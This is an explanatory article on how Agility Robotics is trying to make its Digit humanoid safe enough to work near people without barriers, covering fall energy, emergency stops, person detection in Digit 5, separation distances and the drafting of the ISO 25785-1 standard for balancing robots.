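# Peggy Johnson and Agility Robotics on making humanoid robots safe to work near people

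## Why Digit has worked behind barriers

Digit is a two-legged robot that carries bins and boxes in warehouses and factories. Its maker, Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, grew out of Oregon State University in 2015, began selling Digit in 2020 and joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Rojas, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, 2026). In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, its first model for use without barriers. Before that model, every Digit at a customer's site worked in a work cell, an area closed off by panels, gates or laser barriers. People stay out of the cell while the robot runs. Peggy Johnson, the company's chief executive, calls safety around people the main obstacle for humanoid robots.

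Johnson spent 24 years at the mobile-chip company Qualcomm, then ran business development at Microsoft and led the augmented-reality company Magic Leap, according to the business podcast Masters of Scale. She took over Agility from its co-founder Damion Shelton in March 2024. In the McKinsey interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, she says she was not the founder and came in to help commercialise the product.

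### Digit 4 and its work

The robot she inherited, Digit 4, dates from March 2023. It stands about 1.75 metres (5 feet 9 inches) tall and lifts about 16 kg (35 pounds). Published weights differ. Leak (2024), in *QA8*, gave 140 pounds (64 kg) in June 2024, and ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* gives 85 kg from Johnson's appearance at a Barcelona trade show in March 2025. Johnson told McKinsey 160 pounds and Nikkei Asia 73 kg, which are the same weight. OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* summarises the Nikkei interview. Both conversations predate Digit 5, and 73 kg is the best-supported figure for the older model.

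At a South Carolina plant of Schaeffler, a German maker of vehicle parts, Digit carries 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, taking about a minute per trip, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, an article that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. At a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO, it moves goods to and from wheeled robots. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the Latin American retailer Mercado Libre also use it. By September 2026, Digit was working in nine customer facilities and had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

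Amazon's status as a customer is less clear. Shelton (2026) named Amazon among Agility's customers in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, but when GeekWire asked in June 2026 whether Amazon was an active customer, a spokesperson mentioned only completed pilots. Shelton also told the senators that Digit does its tasks "alongside human coworkers", which in practice meant in the same building but on the other side of a barrier.

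Johnson told Leak that Digit has legs so that it can go where people go, including stairs and uneven ground. She added that a wheeled robot needs a wider base to reach a high shelf without tipping, and the wider base no longer fits down the aisle. But when a writer for Quanta Magazine (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst, an Agility co-founder and specialist in legged walking, in March 2026 whether Digit could handle any set of stairs or doorway, he said, "Not reliably."

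### Why cutting the power is not enough

Legs also make it risky to stop a robot by cutting its power, a long-standing safety measure. A robot arm on a factory floor stops when it loses power, and so does a wheeled cart. Digit stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, a property called actively controlled stability or dynamic stability. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, who chairs a study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE, told MIT Technology Review in June 2025 that a traditional robot stops when someone hits the red button and cuts the power. A humanoid, he said, will probably fall over, which may be the greater danger.

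The same article describes a Digit that seemed to be moving boxes normally at a trade show in March, then collapsed face first onto the concrete and dropped its bin. Read literally, that means March 2025, but the magazine may have meant the better-documented falls at the ProMat show in Chicago in March 2023. *Do robots get tired of working, too?* (Swann, 2023) fact-checked a viral video from that show. Agility counted about 20 hours of live demonstrations, a 99% success rate and "a couple of falls", or roughly one fall every ten hours for a prototype. Its spokesperson thought the likely cause was a software bug or a minor sensor error, which would usually only stall a wheeled cart.

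If Digit's centre of mass is about a metre up, the 73 kg robot releases roughly 600 joules when it falls, about as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from three metres. In the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that the motors add to this energy. When a walking robot starts to tip, they pump energy into the legs to recover its balance. The legs shed the excess by pushing against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds if the recovery works, but if it fails, the metal legs swing through the air with that energy still in them and hit whatever is in the way.

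Brooks also warns against judging the safety of full-size humanoids from videos of people standing beside small ones. If a robot's proportions stay the same, its mass grows with the cube of its height, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy for the same movements. If it simply topples, it releases about sixteen times the energy, because the greater mass also falls from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from any full-size walking robot, and mentions in a reply to a reader that he was once much too close to a Digit when it fell.

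Digit could also hurt someone without falling. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that an arm hitting a person's throat with a fraction of the force needed to carry a 15 kg load could badly injure them.

### What Agility added, and what was still missing

*Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics' own history of Digit's safety equipment, acknowledges that safety was "far from a priority" in the research years, when only the team that built the robots used them. Commercial work, including a 2023 deployment at Amazon, changed that.

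Up to the third generation, Digit's only functional safety (protection that depends on a control system working correctly) was a remote emergency stop, or E-stop. It relied on a person watching the robot, and pressing it presumably made the robot fall, since a controlled stop was only added later.

Agility then added a safety controller, a dedicated computer that can override the robot's main control system to reach a safe state. This first controller sat outside the robot and gave the company a proper safety interface instead of a single button, but it depended on a communication link, and Digit would fall when the link had trouble. Most industrial safety systems shut down when they lose a signal, which is sound for a conveyor but created a new hazard in a robot that needs power to stand.

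The next version put the safety controller on board, where it could intervene if the main system had a software bug or made a bad decision. Agility Robotics showed this equipment at ProMat in March 2025, along with an emergency stop button on the robot's body and a wireless pendant, a hand-held control that lets a customer's staff intervene. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) also lists a fail-safe protocol for messages between the safety devices.

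The Category 1 stop was the change that dealt most directly with falling. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, from heise online, explains that pressing the emergency switch no longer cuts power at once. Instead, the motors stay on until the robot has come to rest. A lost connection now triggers the same controlled stop. Velagapudi described it to MIT Technology Review as a set period in which the robot tries to reach a safe state. It might let go of its load and get down on all fours before shutting off.

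The Robot Report noted in April 2025 that the onboard controller's safety functions meet performance level d (PL d). This reliability grade corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure every ten million hours and one every million hours. A "dangerous failure" leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it. At the weaker end of the range, a single robot would run for a million hours on average, or 114 years without a break, between such failures. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would log 7.3 million hours a year and could have between one and seven such failures. Digit's 65,000 hours in service are far too few to confirm such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the components and circuit design.

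Agility judged all of this "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" near the robot, and kept the barriers because of what it calls motion and stability risks. That judgement is understandable, because the robot keeps moving until a Category 1 stop is complete. The stop also works only while the motors, battery and balance software are working, so it cannot help a robot that has lost power.

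The other weakness is that PL d measures how dependably a safety function runs once triggered. It doesn't measure whether the robot can detect people, and Digit 4 could not. According to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, the robot at Schaeffler had no equipment for detecting people nearby, so it worked behind plexiglass.

The cell made up for both. It kept people out of reach of a fall, and it could do the detecting that the robot could not. Velagapudi told Rocking Robots that if someone enters the cell, the safety system makes the robot power down. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, Digit later passed a field inspection at an online retailer's fulfilment site, carried out by a testing laboratory that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognises. This was real outside scrutiny, but every Digit in the field then worked behind barriers, so the result applies to the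 robot and its cell together.

### Johnson's reasons

Johnson's own explanations start with AI being unreliable. Agility uses AI to teach Digit new tasks faster than engineers could program them, though the robot does not depend on it entirely. She told McKinsey that "AI can hallucinate" and that the company cannot allow "a humanoid this big and heavy to act upon a wrong answer". In Barcelona she had Digit pick up a yellow sponge and drop it in a bin on a spoken command, which Google's Gemini 2 model interpreted. She told the audience that even that could go wrong: "It's why you don't want AI to completely control a robot right now."

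This is a good reason to let a separate, simpler computer overrule the AI, but it only partly explains the barriers. A bug and a sensor error likely caused the 2023 falls, and a Digit with entirely conventional programming would still weigh 73 kg and need power to stand.

She also says that workers have to trust the robots to share a workplace with them. Her evidence for this is thin and partly about something else, since the first worry she reports from the shop floor is whether the robot will take people's jobs. Her account of the customers is more relevant. She says their "number-one worry" is keeping a limited pool of workers as safe as possible, so a company that buys a robot to prevent back injuries is going to have little tolerance for one that might injure workers by falling on them.

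Johnson told McKinsey that robotics companies in the United States have, "arguably, a higher bar for safety to meet" than those in China, and she cited OSHA as an example. She expects the rules to tighten for humanoids because they are powerful and mobile, while most factory automation stays in place.

The reason Johnson gives most often is commercial. "I would say the biggest bottleneck is safety; safety around humans," she told Nikkei Asia, adding that the real market opportunity lies outside the cell. Customers have told her they want Digit to fetch a box from the loading dock and bring it back to a workstation, which a robot confined to a cell can't do. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg, in the article that Claims Journal carried, that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If Diez meant feet, those cells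 would enclose 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres).

Confining Digit to a cell may be a bigger drawback than the lost floor space. Agility gives the robot legs so that it can go wherever people go, but the cell keeps it in one spot, where a fixed arm or a wheeled machine could often compete. Brooks argues more generally that if humanoids are not going to share space with people, a company might as well build a special-purpose machine for the job.

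Johnson did not always treat safety as a top priority. When Leak asked in 2024 for her main priorities and challenges, she named fundraising, choosing among customers who wanted trials, showing a return on investment and keeping up the pace of innovation. She mentioned safety mostly as a selling point ("It's safe; it's compliant"), though she also said that better safety standards would open fields such as health care. By November 2024, however, she said in a press release from Agility Robotics (2024) that scaling up would require humanoids to work "outside of the safety cages they are in today".

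The shift is consistent with Agility learning from its first sites how much the cell restricts sales. It also suits the company because safety is the main selling point of its next product. Agility badly needs the larger market, since it had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 on revenue of about $1.8 million. Safety is not the only obstacle, because outside its cell Digit would still meet stairs and doorways, which Hurst says it cannot reliably manage.

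### Do all humanoids have to work in cells?

Johnson has described this restriction in different ways. In March 2025 she told Mobile World Live, "Right now, all humanoids operate inside of a work cell," which describes current practice. She told McKinsey and Nikkei Asia that they *have to*, which sounds like a rule. In Barcelona she said that no humanoid was "certified to operate outside of a protected area", and blamed both the technology and the regulators.

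"Have to" is too strong as a statement of law. Agility Robotics says it built Digit to meet a list of industrial safety standards in order to satisfy OSHA's "General Duty Clause". The standards are voluntary. The clause is binding, but it only requires employers in general terms to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and it does not prescribe a cell. It still puts indirect pressure on employers to keep the barrier, because Agility itself says Digit 4 is not safe enough to be near people without one, and an employer who removed it would struggle to call the hazard unrecognised. The remark about certification is accurate in a similarly limited way, since no finished safety standard yet covers robots that must balance.

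Johnson's claim is better supported as a description of industrial practice. An unnamed commenter on Brooks's essay, who writes as a member of Agility's staff, points out that robotics generally accepts the work cell and that humanoids are "nothing special" in this. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning none that could safely share a space with people without barriers. Both sources are from Agility, but the wider market offers some support for what they say. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* cites a McKinsey consultant's count of around 200 humanoids in factories worldwide and describes most makers other than Agility as still in pilots or trials, such as BMW's test of Figure's robots. It is harder to establish whether each of those pilots fenced off its robots.

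The statement does not hold outside industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that one of Tesla's Optimus humanoids fell over backwards while handing out bottles of water at a company event in Miami in December 2025. The robot was not in a work cell, and no rule had confined it to one. In its own history, Agility acknowledges that such robots exist, mentions demonstrations in which machines bump into or strike people, and concludes that their makers "have not prioritized their safety architectures".

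Keeping Digit in a cell was partly Agility's choice. Shelton told the Senate that starting in controlled environments and gaining experience there was the "fastest and most responsible path" to general-purpose robots, and that safety had often lagged behind technical ability in self-driving vehicles. But a maker that wants Schaeffler or Toyota as a customer more or less has to accept the cell until its robot can detect people and stop safely before reaching them.

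## How a humanoid is meant to work near people without barriers

Agility plans to take Digit out of its cell by making it "cooperatively safe," the company's term for a robot that works in the same space as people, at a safe distance from them and without barriers. In a talk that Tech Briefs (2025) reported, Melonee Wise distinguished this from collaborative safety, which applies when a person and a robot can touch the same piece at the same time. Cooperative safety applies when they can be in the same place but don't touch the same things. A robot that hands a box to a worker would need collaborative safety, but cooperative safety is enough if the robot puts the box on a table and backs away before the worker picks it up.

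The terms are not settled, even at Agility. The staff member who commented on Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* wrote of a "collaboratively safe robot that can leave the workcell", apparently meaning what Wise calls cooperative. ISO, the international standards body, has also used "collaborative" for robots that only keep their distance.

Johnson told McKinsey that if she and a humanoid are walking toward each other in an aisle, it has to "first recognize I'm a human, not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself so that it can't put her in danger. Both steps are difficult. Many safety sensors measure how far away an object is but don't identify it. Digit can switch off its arms while standing, but it has to lower itself before it can switch off its legs.

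### Why the rule for wheeled robots does not fit

Wheeled robots already share warehouse floors with people. Wise said they do this mainly by avoiding contact: they monitor distances and stop when a person gets too close. A humanoid can't simply copy them, partly because it has to keep its balance and partly because "the core value of a humanoid is to go out and touch things".

A cart can stop for anything in its path, because it loses only a few seconds if the obstacle is a pillar. Digit has to reach into shelves and put its hands on bins and conveyor belts, so it couldn't work if a sensor stopped it near every object. Under cooperative safety, the robot still stops near people but can keep working near objects, so it has to be able to tell them apart.

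Wise named seven challenges that the industry must meet before humanoids can leave the cell. Tech Briefs gives them as bare headings. In ordinary engineering terms they come to roughly this:

- **Safety faults:** the robot has to notice when its own safety equipment fails, and must not fall on someone as a result.
- **Human-robot interaction:** people nearby need to be able to tell what the robot is about to do.
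- **Safety zones:** the areas in which a person's presence triggers a response have to move with the robot.
- **Safety responses:** the robot needs something better to do than cut its power.
- **Payload control:** it has to keep hold of its load, including during a sudden stop.
- **Safe manipulators:** its arms and grippers must not crush, pinch or strike anyone.
- **Human detection:** it has to recognise people reliably, whatever they are doing.

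### How Digit 5 responds to a person

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without barriers, on 15 September 2026 in the press release *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The robot is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kg and can lift 23 kg, according to *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026), a report on the Russian science site N + 1. It is 77% heavier than the 73 kg Digit 4, a larger increase than Johnson suggested when she told McKinsey that the next Digit would be "a little bit heavier". Its knees now bend like a person's instead of backwards.

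Cameras and other sensors send data to IGX Thor, a computing platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that sits inside the robot and runs AI software to detect people. Because the computer is on board, the robot can keep detecting people when the warehouse network is down. IGX Thor works with Halos for Robotics, a safety system that NVIDIA extended from self-driving vehicles to robots in June 2026. Agility was the first company to adopt Halos for Robotics, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese trade report.

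The same report describes an independent safety controller inside Digit 5 that starts a graded response as soon as the sensors detect someone inside the danger range. Digit 4 already had an onboard safety controller, but nothing on the robot could supply it with people's locations.

Agility gives Digit 5 three basic responses, which the release lists as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Digit 5 can step out of the way of someone walking towards it, or stand still while someone passes. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Velagapudi says the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. This range of responses matters commercially because a robot that sat down whenever anyone came into view would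 get little done in a busy warehouse.

Digit 5 also gives visual and sound signals before it moves, which is Agility's answer to Wise's point about human-robot interaction. The signals may well prevent accidents by making people slow down or step aside. But a safety calculation can't assume that people will notice them, because some will be wearing ear protection or looking at a phone.

Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics for what Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, calls an "outside-in" approach. FORT supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and off-robot sensing systems that give Digit information its own sensors can't. The pendant helps only if somebody is watching. The off-robot sensing is more important because it could detect people before Digit's own sensors do.

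That help would have to reach the robot over a communication link, which was the weak point of Agility's first safety controller. A lost connection no longer makes Digit fall, but a network fault could still stop a large part of a fleet at once.

### How much distance the robot needs

"A safe distance" can be calculated. ISO gave a formula for it in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content has since gone into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The formula gives the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot reach a safe state before contact. With the last three terms of the ISO version gathered into one margin, it reads:

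S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + D_s + M

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s the time it then takes to stop, and D_s the distance it covers while stopping. The margin M allows for errors in locating the person and the robot, and for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Agility. A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety engineers usually assume, and the robot walks towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 0.8 seconds to stop. The last column adds two seconds for the robot to sit down.

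| Part of the distance | Stop | Stop, then sit |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps walking | 1.6 m | 4.8 m |
| Robot walks on before reacting | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Robot's travel while stopping | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Margins | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| **Total** | **2.5 m** | **5.7 m** |

Sitting more than doubles the distance, entirely because the person covers another 3.2 metres while the robot is getting down. Making the robot walk more slowly has a limited effect, because even a robot standing still would need about 3.8 metres of separation to react and sit.

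These distances are a problem at corners. A person who steps out from behind a rack two metres away is already inside both limits, however good the cameras are. The robot could move very slowly past every blind corner, or off-robot sensors could alert it to the person earlier. The second option is probably the best argument for the FORT partnership.

The formula also doesn't account for the risk that a balancing robot will fall over. It covers how far a machine travels before it stops, on the assumption that a stopped machine is harmless. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall, and if it topples, its head can land about that far from its feet. The 5.7 metres would have to increase to about 7.5 for the robot to be seated before anyone comes within reach of a fall. Wise told her audience that existing standards do not cover humanoids, and the draft standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap.

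### What sitting down does about falls

A falling body releases energy equal to its mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 73 kg robot such as Digit 4, a drop of 0.9 metres releases about 640 joules. If the robot has already lowered itself so that its centre of mass can drop only 0.4 metres, a fall releases about 290 joules. Once the robot is resting on the floor, it needs no power to stay there, so its motors can switch off and it is unlikely to fall.

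Digit 5's weight offsets much of this gain. At 129 kg, the same two drops release about 1,140 and 510 joules. A Digit 5 falling from a crouch therefore hits the floor with nearly 80% of the energy of a Digit 4 falling from its full height. Agility is bringing a considerably heavier robot closer to people, and its safety case depends on the robot rarely falling while anyone is within reach.

Brooks doubts that this will be enough. He predicts that no humanoid will be certified for areas it shares with people until someone designs a biped that is far safer to stand beside or touch. He thinks approval is already very hard to get for wheeled robots, which can't fall on someone merely because they lose power. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the matter, but the physics behind his objection does not depend on it.

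One of Brooks's readers suggested that the robot cut its motors when it senses that it is falling and its limbs are moving too fast. Brooks replied that by then the motors have already put the energy into the limbs, and cutting the power does not remove it. The metal still comes down "like an axe falling on you". He said the only real solution is to stop the robot before it falls.

Brooks's eightfold figure for a robot twice as tall assumes that mass grows with the cube of height, which is true only if the proportions stay the same. Digit's proportions changed between the two models. It grew about 3% taller, which would have added only 11% to its weight if they had stayed the same. Most of the extra mass presumably came from stronger legs, a bigger lifting capacity and the new battery, so height alone is a poor guide to how hard a humanoid hits.

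Sitting down is a fair answer to part of Brooks's objection, because it removes the danger of a fall before the person arrives. Agility can also point out that warehouses accept machines with as much energy. A one-tonne wheeled vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 1,100 joules, roughly the same as a falling Digit 5. But the vehicle can have brakes that engage when the power fails, while Digit has no equivalent once it has started to topple.

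The design is weakest when something goes wrong before the robot has finished sitting down. It might slip on a wet floor, or a motor or the battery might fail during the two or three seconds it takes to sit. The risk lasts longer when Digit 5 stands still to let someone pass, because the 129 kg robot still depends on its motors to stay upright and the person may walk through the area where it would fall. Claims Journal says legged humanoids are less predictable than similar machines on wheels, and riskier near people.

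Carrying a load makes all this harder because the weight pulls the robot forward. Digit 5 can carry up to 50 pounds (23 kg) in front of its body. To sit, the robot has to lower the load with it or put the load down first, and the distance calculation must include the time this takes. Dropping the load is quicker but also dangerous. A full load dropped from the robot's maximum reach of 2.2 metres would release about 490 joules, nearly as much as the robot itself would if it fell from a crouch.

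Agility has given Digit new hip and knee actuators (the motor units that drive the joints), which should help it absorb a loss of balance. Agility says that when testers pulled the floor away, Digit took a step to recover and kept its load, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026). Recovering well makes falls rarer, but it doesn't help a robot that has lost power.

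### Using AI to detect people

Johnson's warning that AI can hallucinate raises a concern about this design. In Digit 4, a simple safety computer could overrule the AI. Digit 5 still has a separate safety controller, but it depends on AI software to detect people. If the software mistakes the person in Johnson's aisle for a pillar, the controller receives no signal to act.

The two positions can be reconciled because a person detector has a much narrower job than a language model, which can produce an endless variety of wrong answers. Engineers can count the detector's mistakes and adjust it so that more of them are harmless. If it mistakes a pillar for a person, Digit stops or sits unnecessarily. The designers can accept many such false alarms in exchange for fewer missed people, but not indefinitely, because customers will not pay for a robot that keeps stopping for no reason.

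The remaining misses have to be extremely rare. A robot that meets ten people an hour and fails to detect one in every 10,000 would miss somebody about once every 1,000 hours. Performance level d, the reliability grade that Digit 4's safety functions meet, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To match that rate, the detector would have to be a thousand times better, missing no more than one person in ten million. The comparison is rough because the grade covers failures of the safety equipment, not the errors of a detector that is working normally.

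As a rule of thumb, engineers need about 30 million independent encounters without a miss to be 95% confident of such a rate. Recorded and simulated scenes can supply many of these if they resemble the customer's warehouse closely enough. The robot also sees an approaching person in many camera frames, so it can miss them in one and still recognise them in another. But the frames are not independent, because someone crouching behind a pallet or half hidden by a large box may be hard to recognise in all of them.

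Agility Robotics proposes two safeguards against this problem. The first is to measure how well the AI performs, which includes finding out where and why it fails, detecting failures as they happen and telling users about the remaining risk. The second is to monitor the robots after deployment, so the company notices when a model performs worse than expected, encounters unforeseen conditions or gradually loses accuracy as its surroundings change ("model drift").

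Agility wants to use these principles in its own robot and include them in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions that it is helping to write. Such a document is useful because conventional safety engineering relies on people inspecting a program to work out what it will do, and nobody can check a trained neural network that way. Agreed methods for measuring the network's errors would give an outside assessor something to test. But the specification is general, so a maker of walking robots would still have to work out how early its robot must recognise a person and how often it may fail to.

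Measuring performance before release is the stronger of the two safeguards, because monitoring can overlook cases where Digit fails to detect a person. A false alarm leaves a record that the robot sat down when no one was there, but after a missed detection, Digit's own log shows only an empty aisle. Agility would learn of the mistake only if a worker reported it or a second system, such as the off-robot sensors, detected the person.

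## Writing a safety standard for robots that must balance

Agility can count how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person or loses its balance, but nobody has yet set a limit it must meet. Agility proposed ISO 25785-1, the first safety standard for industrial robots that must balance, and ISO is drafting it.

### Where the existing standards stop

The proposal reached national standards bodies in early 2025. In Britain the MTA, a trade association for manufacturing technology, published its reasoning with a call for comments by 12 April. According to the proposal, balancing robots were already working in industrial facilities, and ISO had no safety standard for them, either finished or in preparation. The three nearest standards all leave a gap:

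| Standard | What it covers | Why it does not fit Digit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Omits the risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes machines that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not apply in industrial settings |

*Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, adds that some of the rules would not suit a humanoid even if they applied. ISO 13482 requires a design that keeps the robot stable in all circumstances, but a two-legged robot cannot stay stable without power. The rules in ISO 3691-4 on emergency stops, and on handling a load during one, are also hard to transfer to humanoids.

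The United States has its own standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08. A3 is a trade association, the Association for Advancing Automation. The first part of the standard dates from 2020, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the 2026 edition as a reaffirmation with no technical changes. Fraunhofer IPA thinks a humanoid could count as a mobile robot under R15.08, but that the drafters did not have humanoids in mind. ISO is also drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots in general, ISO 26058-1, but it excludes balancing machines from that one too.

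### What legal force a standard has

ISO 25785-1 will be a Type C standard, which applies to one kind of machine. Type A standards give principles for all machinery, and Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines. Performance level d, for example, comes from a Type B standard, ISO 13849-1. Where a Type C standard differs from a Type A or Type B standard, designers follow the Type C standard. This lets the drafters define a safe stop for a machine that may fall over without power.

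Compliance with the standard will be voluntary. In the US, OSHA enforces employers' duties, and the robotics chapter of its technical manual for inspectors lists OSHA's own standards separately from those of ANSI and ISO. An industry standard can still matter under the General Duty Clause, because it helps show which hazards the industry recognises and what an employer could have done about them.

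European law puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 with no overlap, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of NSAI, Ireland's national standards body. The regulation does not require a cell, but an autonomous mobile machine must travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. Losing the remote-control connection must not create a danger, a requirement that would have been hard to meet with Digit's first safety controller.

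The regulation lets most manufacturers assess their own machines. An outside body must approve machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, a rule aimed at systems that perform safety functions. Digit 5 uses machine learning to detect people, so it might need that approval. Agility could argue that a neural network does not evolve if it stops learning before it leaves the factory.

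A voluntary standard gains legal weight in Europe once the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. DIN, the German standards body, gives 2 March 2026 as the start date of its project to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European and German standard. Listing could take much longer. NSAI reports that reviewers handled 243 requests to assess standards for listing between March 2024 and March 2025 and found 198 (81%) non-compliant.

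### Which robots the draft covers

ISO's draft applies to industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning those that could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the definition includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

The drafters avoid the word "humanoid". Wise told Automation World that most people would struggle to define it, because they would have to decide whether a humanoid needs legs or two arms, and whether it can have wheels. The word would also group robots by shape rather than by whether they need power to stay upright. A humanoid upper body on a broad wheeled base stays upright when the power fails, while a four-legged robot may collapse.

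The IEEE study group on humanoids came to a similar view. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) decline to define "humanoid" and recommend classifying robots by their structure, abilities and use. One of their example scales grades movement from 0, for a robot fixed in place, to 4, for one that can climb using handrails. Robots at level 1 stay upright with the power off, while those at level 2 need active control to balance. ISO's definition separates these two levels. Digit, which balances by stepping, would be at level 3.

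ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, such as warehouses and factories but not homes or supermarket aisles. In 2024 Johnson hoped that better safety standards would open up health care, but ISO lists medical and rehabilitation robots as examples of non-industrial use. The back rooms of hospitals and shops, which Agility Robotics mentions as possible later markets, might still fall within the draft's scope.

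The draft also excludes robots that a person steers the whole time, such as a humanoid that an operator drives by remote control, as well as robots that people ride or wear, road vehicles and floor-cleaning machines. It does not address the hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres, or loads such as acid and molten metal, so a frozen-food warehouse that wanted Digit would have to assess the cold separately.

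Part 1 covers only the robot, and a robot that meets every requirement in it could still be dangerous in a badly laid-out aisle. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, the work of fitting robots into a particular workplace. Part 2 may matter more for taking Digit out of its cell, because the distance Digit must keep from people depends partly on blind corners and walking routes that Agility does not control.

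### Setting goals and finding ways to test them

Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the ISO working group, wants the standard to set the goal and leave the method to designers. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the group, describes the same approach in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). This is sensible for a young technology. Digit 5 can sit down when someone approaches, but another robot might do better to step away or lower itself onto four legs. A rule requiring sitting would write Agility's design into an international standard.

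But a goal is only useful if someone can test whether a robot meets it. Prather and Keller call stability the "critical bottleneck" because it is where the industry most urgently needs performance measures and ways to validate safety. They suggest that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. The three have to progress together, or ISO could require a robot to withstand a push before anyone has agreed on how strong the push should be.

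The study group considers most warehouse risks manageable with existing standards, but it wants extra guidance on stability for handovers and crowded aisles, where Johnson wants Digit to work. Digit 5 is also heavy, at about twice the 66 kg average for humanoids in the group's survey.

American companies may get some guidance from a companion technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, which also covers dynamically stable industrial robots. Agility is contributing to it. A technical report offers information and advice, so it would not give an assessor binding requirements to check.

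### From proposal to publication

The working group prepares a first draft, the wider technical committee reviews it, and then ISO's national members vote. According to the Serbian standards body's copy of ISO's record, a comment period on the working draft closed on 21 June 2025. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft. The latest stage on ISO's project page is 30.20, "CD consultation initiated", so both national ballots apparently had not yet taken place in December 2026.

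At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve the next version, the draft International Standard (ISO, 2026). The final draft must pass a second ballot with the same threshold. If 40 countries voted, 11 of them could block the standard.

Novanta dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Fraunhofer IPA also expects publication in 2028, while Automation World reported in July 2025 that completion could take up to four years. In September 2025, Aaron Prather, who leads the IEEE group, expected standards for humanoids to take another 18 to 36 months, according to Hernández Dalas in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, a repost of a Robot Report article. The early end of that range, March 2027, now looks unrealistic for ISO 25785-1.

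Automation World and Fraunhofer IPA both misprint the draft's number as 25875. The mistake is easy to miss because ISO 25874 is a real project on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots.

### Are manufacturers writing their own rules?

Kevin Reese, a safety engineer at Agility, is the project leader. Tech Briefs lists him as a leader of the US delegation, along with Vicentini and Carole Franklin, A3's director of robotics standards. Franklin and Reese also gave a joint presentation, *Humanoids, Legged Robotics, & Other Mobile Robot Developments* (2025), at a robot safety conference. Johnson speaks publicly about the work, but there is no evidence that she drafts the text.

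Agility describes its own role in different ways. In one company text, it says it is "contributing to and leading projects" in the ISO and A3 groups. In another, *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, it says it "helped write" the standard, which is premature because the draft still has to pass its ballots.

Two of the three people in the US leadership therefore work for companies whose robots the standard will cover, and the third works for the industry's trade association. Shelton (2026) presented this as a strength in *Less Hype, More Help*, his March Senate testimony, saying that Agility and partners such as Boston Dynamics had been able to focus on developing "responsible, industry-led safety standards". One objection is that manufacturers benefit from requirements their existing designs already meet. Leaving the method to designers also gives them considerable discretion.

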